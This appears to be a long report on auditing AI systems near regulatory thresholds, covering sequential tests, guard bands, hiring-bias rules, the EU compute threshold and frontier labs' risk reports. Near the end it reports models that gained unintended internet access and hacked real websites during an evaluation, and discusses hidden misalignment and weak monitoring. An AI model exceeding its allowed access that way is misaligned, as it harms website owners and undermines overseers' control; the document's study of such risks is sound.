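A test with a fixed sample needs about 12,000 queries whatever the true rate. A sequential test takes longest on systems inside the indifference zone, the range of rates where the auditor has decided the verdict matters least. When the true rate is about 1.8%, the test takes 9,500 queries on average, and the system is still about as likely to pass as to fail. A cap on the number of queries prevents such long audits, but the auditor then needs another rule for audits that reach the cap.

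### Two opposed hypotheses

Wald's test requires the auditor to follow a fixed plan. Real auditors often look at early results, change what they test and stop when they think they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) allows all of this. It treats the auditor as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no way of betting or stopping makes a profit on average, and the chance of ever holding 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis whenever the total reaches 20 units. Statisticians call such evidence anytime-valid.

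For the chatbot, the auditor bets against "the rate is at least 2%" by multiplying the money by 0.8 after each harmful reply and by about 1.004 after each harmless one. The average factor is exactly 1 if the true rate is 2%, and lower if the rate is higher. After 24 harmful replies in 1,500 queries, the auditor has 1.9 units. A similar bet against "the rate is at most 2%", which pays best if the rate is about 2.4%, leaves 0.19 units. Both amounts are far below 20 units, so the audit is inconclusive.

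Zhou and colleagues apply the method to a harder problem, finding a group of inputs on which a system performs badly. They use two hypotheses:

- *The model's null* is that the system meets a target score on every group that makes up at least a given share of inputs. Rejecting it proves that the system has a weakness.
- *The auditor's null* is that within a set budget, the auditor's search will settle on groups where the system misses the target. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

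At most one of the two null hypotheses can be true, so the auditor can test both at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test of the auditor's null can do better than chance before the budget runs out, because the search for a weakness might still succeed. The system can therefore fail early, but it can pass only once the budget is spent. A pass shows that the system is sound everywhere only if the auditor's method is certain to find any weakness eventually and the budget is large enough.

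The simplest version of the test also has an indifference zone. The auditor bets that a group's score is a chosen amount below the target. If the score falls short by less than that, the auditor's money may grow slowly or not at all.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answers science questions and made it worse at chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 answers. Auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often missed it and passed the system. The researchers warn that readers could mistake such a pass for proof of robustness. An auditor who learned from earlier answers found the weakness much more often, but needed more answers to pass a system without a weakness.

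Another audit covered a language model that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a target of 83%, it would pass on its average but fail on its worst categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on those categories without being given each question's category.

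### Provisional approval

A regulator can let an undetermined system operate on a small scale while the auditor collects more evidence. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, models the choice as a traffic light. If wrongly approving a technology would be far worse than wrongly blocking it, the regulator should block it without waiting for more evidence. If wrongly blocking it would be far worse, the regulator should approve it. Between these extremes, Kaivanto argues for an amber light, "wait and monitor".

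Regulatory sandboxes, which let a firm try out a product under supervision for a limited time, are one way to do this. They limit the damage from a false pass. If the chatbot's true rate is 2.2%, for example, a trial of 100,000 replies produces about 200 more harmful replies than the limit allows. If the true rate is 1.6%, grading 12,000 of the trial's replies would probably be enough to show that the chatbot meets the limit. A trial also measures behaviour in real use, which an audit before release can only estimate.

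Both sides benefit, though the users in the trial bear the risk. Kaivanto argues that sandboxes suit specific applications of general-purpose models but not the models themselves. A sandbox limits what can go wrong by restricting the scale and setting of use, which is difficult for a model that people can use for almost anything.

### Replacing the cliff with a slope

Mistakes near a limit matter so much because the consequences change abruptly there. *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer, 2022) studies similar jumps in decisions about people. In one of its examples, based on a real scoring tool, two neighbours face the same criminal charge. The one who moved house seven months ago is released, while the one who moved six months ago stays in custody. The paper also traces a legal debate about such cut-offs, in which Adam Kolber, Lee Fennell and other legal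 scholars favour making consequences rise gradually where possible.

For the chatbot, a regulator could charge $10,000 for each tenth of a percentage point by which the measured rate exceeds 1%. At a measured rate of 1.6%, the owner pays $60,000, with a standard error of about $32,000. The charge is imprecise, but a small measurement error changes it only slightly. Each improvement also saves the owner money, so they have no special reason to stop at 2%.

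Bambauer and colleagues also explain why the law still uses sharp cut-offs. Graduated rules are expensive to administer, and people know in advance what they have to do when the cut-off is clear. Some decisions can't be graduated at all. A court either has jurisdiction or doesn't, and the owner either publishes a model's weights or keeps them private. A charge also lets a rich owner pay to continue causing harm, so a regulator may still want an absolute limit further from the boundary.

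### Repairing the system

An owner may prefer to move the system away from the boundary. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, turn a property tester into a repair tool. Suppose a model predicts how long cancer patients will survive, and its predictions should never rise with the stage of the disease. The owner can't retrain it. Their method replaces each prediction with an interval:

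1. Choose a basic check with one-sided error that rejects models more often the further they are from the property, like one round of the linearity test.
2. Adapt the check to intervals, so that it accepts if some choice of values inside them would satisfy it.
3. Run the check on n calibration records and count the rejections.
4. Widen the intervals until (rejections + 1)/(n + 1) is at most a chosen level α.

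With 999 calibration records and α = 5%, the method allows up to 49 rejections. The check will then reject a new record at most 5% of the time, on average over possible calibration sets. The intervals therefore probably contain a set of predictions that nearly has the property. The original model still has its flaw, and users get less precise answers.

The same calculation could set the strictness of a chatbot's safety filter, as long as a stricter filter never lets through a reply that a looser one would block. With a 2% target and 1,500 calibration queries, it allows 29 failures, so the chatbot in the example would need no repair. The guarantee covers only the average over many calibrations, so it is nearly as lenient as comparing the result directly with the limit. An owner who has to prove compliance needs a stricter filter and then a new audit of the filtered chatbot. The filter will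 also block some harmless replies, which makes the chatbot less useful.

### Choosing a rule by the cost of errors

The two errors rarely cost the same. Let v be the probability that the system violates the limit, given the evidence. Failing it is the cheaper choice on average when

v × cost of a false pass > (1 − v) × cost of a false fail.

If every failure rate was equally likely before the audit, 24 failures in 1,500 queries give v ≈ 15%. The auditor should fail the chatbot only if a false pass is more than about 5.5 times as harmful as a false fail.

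This formula also shows when each of the earlier rules makes sense. Requiring the owner to prove compliance at the 95% level makes sense if a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false fail. Requiring the auditor to prove a violation at that level makes sense if the reverse is true. Comparing the result directly with the limit makes sense if the two errors are about equally bad.

The answer also depends on how common near-boundary systems are. If owners' usual tuning makes every rate between 1.8% and 2.2% equally likely, the same audit result gives v ≈ 36%. The auditor should then fail the chatbot if a false pass is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a false fail. JCGM likewise notes that inspectors make more mistakes when a factory often produces items close to the limit.

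The formula assumes that a false pass does the same harm whatever the true rate, but often the harm grows steadily with the rate. Chatbots at 1.99% and 2.01% differ by one harmful reply in 5,000, so wrongly passing the second does little damage, and using 21 million queries to tell them apart would be wasteful. Graduated charges suit this case well. If even a few extra failures would be disastrous, the owner should have to prove compliance, and the limit is probably too high. If a fail would mean a public accusation of discrimination, the case for making the auditor prove a violation is stronger. Provisional approval is most useful when both kinds of error would do serious harm at full scale but a trial can keep the harm small.

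### Owners who exploit the rule

An owner who knows the rule may aim for the promise gap. Jiang and Yang note that manufacturers may tune their processes to operate near a threshold because extra quality costs money, and their data on 880 manufactured dimensions suggest that this is common. Whether this hurts the public depends on where the gap lies. If the auditor has to prove a violation, a chatbot at 2.4% usually passes, and the owner gains from breaking the limit. If the owner has to prove compliance, the gap lies below the limit. A chatbot at 1.9% then passes only about 6% of the time with 1,500 queries, so the owner has to make it safer or pay for a larger audit. With 12,000 queries, a chatbot at 1.6% passes 95% of the time.

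Owners may also repeat the audit until they pass. Under the strictest rule in the first table, a chatbot at exactly 2% has a 3.4% chance of passing one audit, but about a 50% chance of passing at least one of 20. Cen and Alur warn that fresh samples alone don't solve this problem, especially when nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be. Anytime-valid evidence solves it for an unchanged system, because the auditor carries the evidence over from one attempt to the next. The chance of ever wrongly proving compliance then stays below 5%, but only if the owner can't hide bad results, so owners should have to register each audit before it starts.

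Each new version of the system needs new evidence, so an owner can make trivial changes to get another chance to pass. To limit this, the regulator can allow an error probability of 2.5% for the first version and halve it for each later version. The total error probability never exceeds 5%, but an honest owner who updates often will face larger and larger audits.

No theorem determines the width of the band, so it is an obvious target for lobbying. ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another. It also describes anti-doping laboratories, which all use the same fixed band for a given substance, whatever their own precision. In an AI audit, if the band for proving a violation widened with the auditor's uncertainty, owners would look for the least precise auditor.

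A regulator can also publish the ratio it used to set the band, which is how many times as bad it considers a false pass as a false fail. An owner who wants the chatbot's allowance raised from 20 failures to 30 then has to argue that a false pass is about as bad as a false fail, rather than 19 times as bad. People who know nothing about statistics can dispute that claim.

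## How laws and AI laboratories treat systems near a threshold

Few laws or laboratory policies define a range near the threshold where a system counts as neither passing nor failing, and fewer still give a reason for the width of that range. Most do settle who bears the risk when a result is uncertain, though often indirectly, through a presumption, an exception for small samples or the choice of what to measure.

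### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how they would judge hiring tests. Under their four-fifths rule, a test generally shows adverse impact if it selects any race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In property-testing terms, the property is the set of tests for which every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest.

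A ratio of 0.79 is evidence of discrimination, but it doesn't decide the case. The threshold mainly determines when the employer has to justify the test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the challenger can win by pointing to an alternative that serves the employer as well and harms the group less.

The ratio is unreliable in small samples. Suppose a screening tool selects 20 of 40 men and 15 of 40 women. The ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would have raised it to exactly 0.8, which is acceptable. A tool that gave every applicant the same 50% chance would produce a ratio below 0.8, against either women or men, about three times in ten.

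The guidelines therefore allow the agencies to disregard a low ratio when the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. The agencies may then look at results over a longer period, or at the same test in use elsewhere. A ratio above 0.8 can still show adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. For example, if a tool selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but the difference is about seven times its standard error.

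Property testing describes the four-fifths rule fairly well. The rule's exceptions create an undecided region around a selection-rate ratio of 0.8. The region shrinks as the sample grows, and in small samples the employer gets the benefit of the doubt. It is widest for selective employers. If a tool selects half of one group, distinguishing a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 0.8 with a 5% chance of error each way requires about 540 applicants per group, by the normal approximation. If the tool selects only 5% of that group, the same test requires about 9,300 per group.

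The rule has never bound the courts. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a plurality of the Supreme Court called it no more than a rule of thumb. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern policies that are neutral as written but harm one group more than others. Private lawsuits remained possible because Congress had written disparate-impact claims into the statute in 1991, and the order couldn't change the statute.

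### A bias audit that nobody can fail

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median.

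This law does not treat any ratio as a failure. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although the figure could help someone sue under another law. The law therefore requires an estimate rather than a test. It sets no thresholds, so it has no promise gap, and applicants and other readers have to decide what the numbers mean.

The city's rules don't require audits to report margins of error, even though chance alone can produce a low ratio. Suppose a tool selects people from ten groups at the same true rate, 30%, and the audit covers 100 people from each. The highest observed rate will typically be about 37% and the lowest about 23%, so the published table will show a ratio of about 0.6 when the true ratio is 1. When calculating the ratios, an auditor may exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removes the noisiest figures but also leaves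 the smallest groups out of the comparison.

An audit based on the median can also miss unfairness. An employer might interview only the top 5% of scorers. If the same share of each of two groups scored above the median, the audit would report a ratio of 1, even if everyone in the top 5% came from one group.

The city's rules use the phrase "statistically significant", which Cen and Alur found unclear, only for a narrow purpose. An employer with too little historical data for a statistically significant audit may use test data.

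### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

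The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users. The burden of proof is therefore on the provider above 10²⁵ and on the Commission below it.

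Property testing describes this compute threshold poorly, because compute is an input to training and nobody queries the model to measure it. Two models trained with the same compute can behave very differently, so a model's distance from the threshold doesn't show how much its behaviour would have to change. But a provider can calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

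Even this number is uncertain. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission asks for an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 0.9 × 10²⁵ could therefore correspond to a true figure of almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

For models already in the systemic-risk class, a voluntary code of practice from the same month comes closer to the engineers' guard band. Companies that sign it agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but it must allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities and for improvements after the test.

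### A certificate for an acceptable failure rate

The four-fifths rule and the compute threshold are both numerical, but neither limits how often a system may fail. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that no major framework for regulating AI sets such a limit. They examine the AI Act, Chinese regulations, the US standards agency's risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention. All require some risk assessment, but none gives a measurable limit or a technical method for showing that a system meets it. Aviation rules, by contrast, limit catastrophic failures of a critical function to one per billion flight hours.

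Levy and Perl propose a two-stage certificate. First, a public authority fixes a maximum failure rate and the range of disturbances a system must withstand, such as glare or scratches on a car's camera. They insist that this is a value judgment, like a speed limit, and that developers shouldn't make it. The developer then tests the system and gets a certificate only if an upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. Their method for an image classifier has four steps:

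1. Draw images that the classifier labels correctly, and make many randomly disturbed copies of each.
2. For each copy, record the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, after a mathematical transformation if necessary. Use the fitted curve to estimate how often the wrong answer would cross a chosen confidence level.
4. Average the estimates over all the images and add an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

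This proposal fits the property-testing model better than the other regimes do. It specifies a property, a distribution of inputs and an error probability, and it requires the owner to prove compliance. Systems just within the limit will fail, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the margin may force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

They underestimate this problem. Their worked example, an automatic braking system, uses the aviation limit of one in a billion. They note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance, but they don't calculate it. With a million images, the margin of error alone is about 0.15% at 99% confidence. Reducing it to one in a billion would take 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. The example also contains no test results, and it compares a rate per disturbed image with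 a limit per hour of driving.

The assumption that scores follow a normal curve is another weak point. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 1,000 scores is usually only a little over three above it. A test on those scores can show that the curve fits the middle of the distribution, but not the far tail, which the certificate depends on. For language models with random typing errors, the scores often fail even the test of normality. Levy and Perl report that the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact value in one comparison. An error of that size would be acceptable for a 5% limit, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

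Because the method starts from images that the classifier gets right, the certificate also ignores those it gets wrong without any disturbance. It doesn't cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and Levy and Perl warn that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Their first stage is more useful than their second. A regulator could publicly set an acceptable failure rate and then use an ordinary binomial test.

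### Laboratories that can't rule a danger out

The leading AI laboratories write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, by Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), gives three conditions for a good threshold: it should be convenient to measure, it should correspond closely to a real threat, and experts who see the results should agree on whether a model has crossed it. The paper recommends settling disputes about the threshold while designing the test, and measuring ability within a margin of the threshold as well as at it.

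Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted some form of margin by 2025:

| Laboratory and policy | Margin before the threshold | Response to unclear evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of May 2025 | Tests must show that a model is well short of the threshold | Treat the model as if it had crossed |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Quick tests have "indicator" scores that suggest a model may have crossed | Investigate further, or apply safeguards as a precaution |
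| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025 | Early-warning tests have alert thresholds below the critical level | Draw up a response plan, which may include more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |

Anthropic applied its rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and with filters aimed at such weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, was still below the threshold and so didn't need these measures.

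In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That spring, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for hacking without reaching the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

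Like guarded acceptance, these rules resolve doubt against the owner, and in that respect the property-testing model describes them well. It describes the laboratories' measurements less well, because the laboratories don't draw attempts at random from the population of possible attackers. Their tests therefore have no known error probability, and a failed attempt proves little about what a model can do.

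The rules are also easier to follow when failing has minor consequences. For Opus 4, a false fail meant extra security and some blocked requests. Stopping development would be a far greater burden, and the commitments to do so have become weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandons the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop development when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

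### A threshold that nobody can measure directly

Under its newer policy, Anthropic publishes periodic reports that argue for an overall level of risk. One of the policy's thresholds is AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. A company that progresses 1.8 times as fast with AI as without it is closer to this threshold than one that progresses 1.3 times as fast. But measuring that distance requires knowing how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

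Indirect measures give conflicting results. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses an unreleased system called Model 2. It was 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, which suggests a small step, and Mowshowitz equates the lead with about a month of progress. A test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers suggests a large step. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

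In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning they no longer registered improvements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, assessed the same models differently. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

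Five days after that review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's financial filing, which bases this conclusion on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, says the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation assesses a single model while the announcement concerns where the research is heading.

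Property testing has no counterpart to this decision, because a tester judges a fixed object and Anthropic acted on a forecast. Acting on a forecast provides a margin, since safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for a clear result may act too late. But the company still decides when to make the forecast. The threshold also fails two of Gekker and colleagues' conditions, since it is hard to measure and informed experts disagreed about whether the July models had crossed it.

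Anthropic also reworded its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological weapons before the August report. Mowshowitz finds the first change acceptable but worries that the second covers only one route to harm, in which AI substitutes for scarce human expertise. He expects laboratories to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed. He would accept relaxing a threshold somewhat on good evidence, but wants much stronger evidence when a particular model is about to cross it.

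### When the reviewer accepts the verdict but not the proof

The August report also covers misalignment, which here means a model doing things that a fully informed, reasonable person would find clearly objectionable. As Mowshowitz describes it, the argument divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown but confined to particular contexts. For each kind,

expected harm = probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented.

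The equation is true by definition, but no test measures its terms directly, so Anthropic supports them with a chain of claims. Its *Risk Report* (2026) states, among other things, that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe. Anthropic is less confident that expected harm is low for the third kind of misalignment, which resembles the hidden triggers discussed earlier.

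The claims together imply a "very low" risk, but Anthropic rated it one category higher, as "low", because of its uncertainty. This margin is a verbal guard band. Mowshowitz agrees with the adjustment but doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. During one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

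In October 2026, three METR researchers published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

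A favourable verdict provides little evidence of safety if a dangerous system would probably have received it too. Suppose 10% of systems are dangerous, and a method passes 95% of safe systems and 80% of dangerous ones. A pass then lowers the probability that a system is dangerous only from 10% to about 8.6%. Nobody knows the real figures for a risk report, which is one reason the model of an audit with a fixed error probability fits such reports badly.

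The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a reader of a finished report can't check random parts of the evidence the way the auditor does in an interactive proof.

METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports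 that the model had automated any key field. Public use had in effect served as a trial, which a cautious regulator would have run on a smaller scale.

Testing alone was also inconclusive for the next generation of models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The tasks were too easy to provide one, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded from the wider trend and a little information from Anthropic that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

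Better access improves such judgments but can make them harder for anyone else to check. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and listed what it had to leave out. Even with this data, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.
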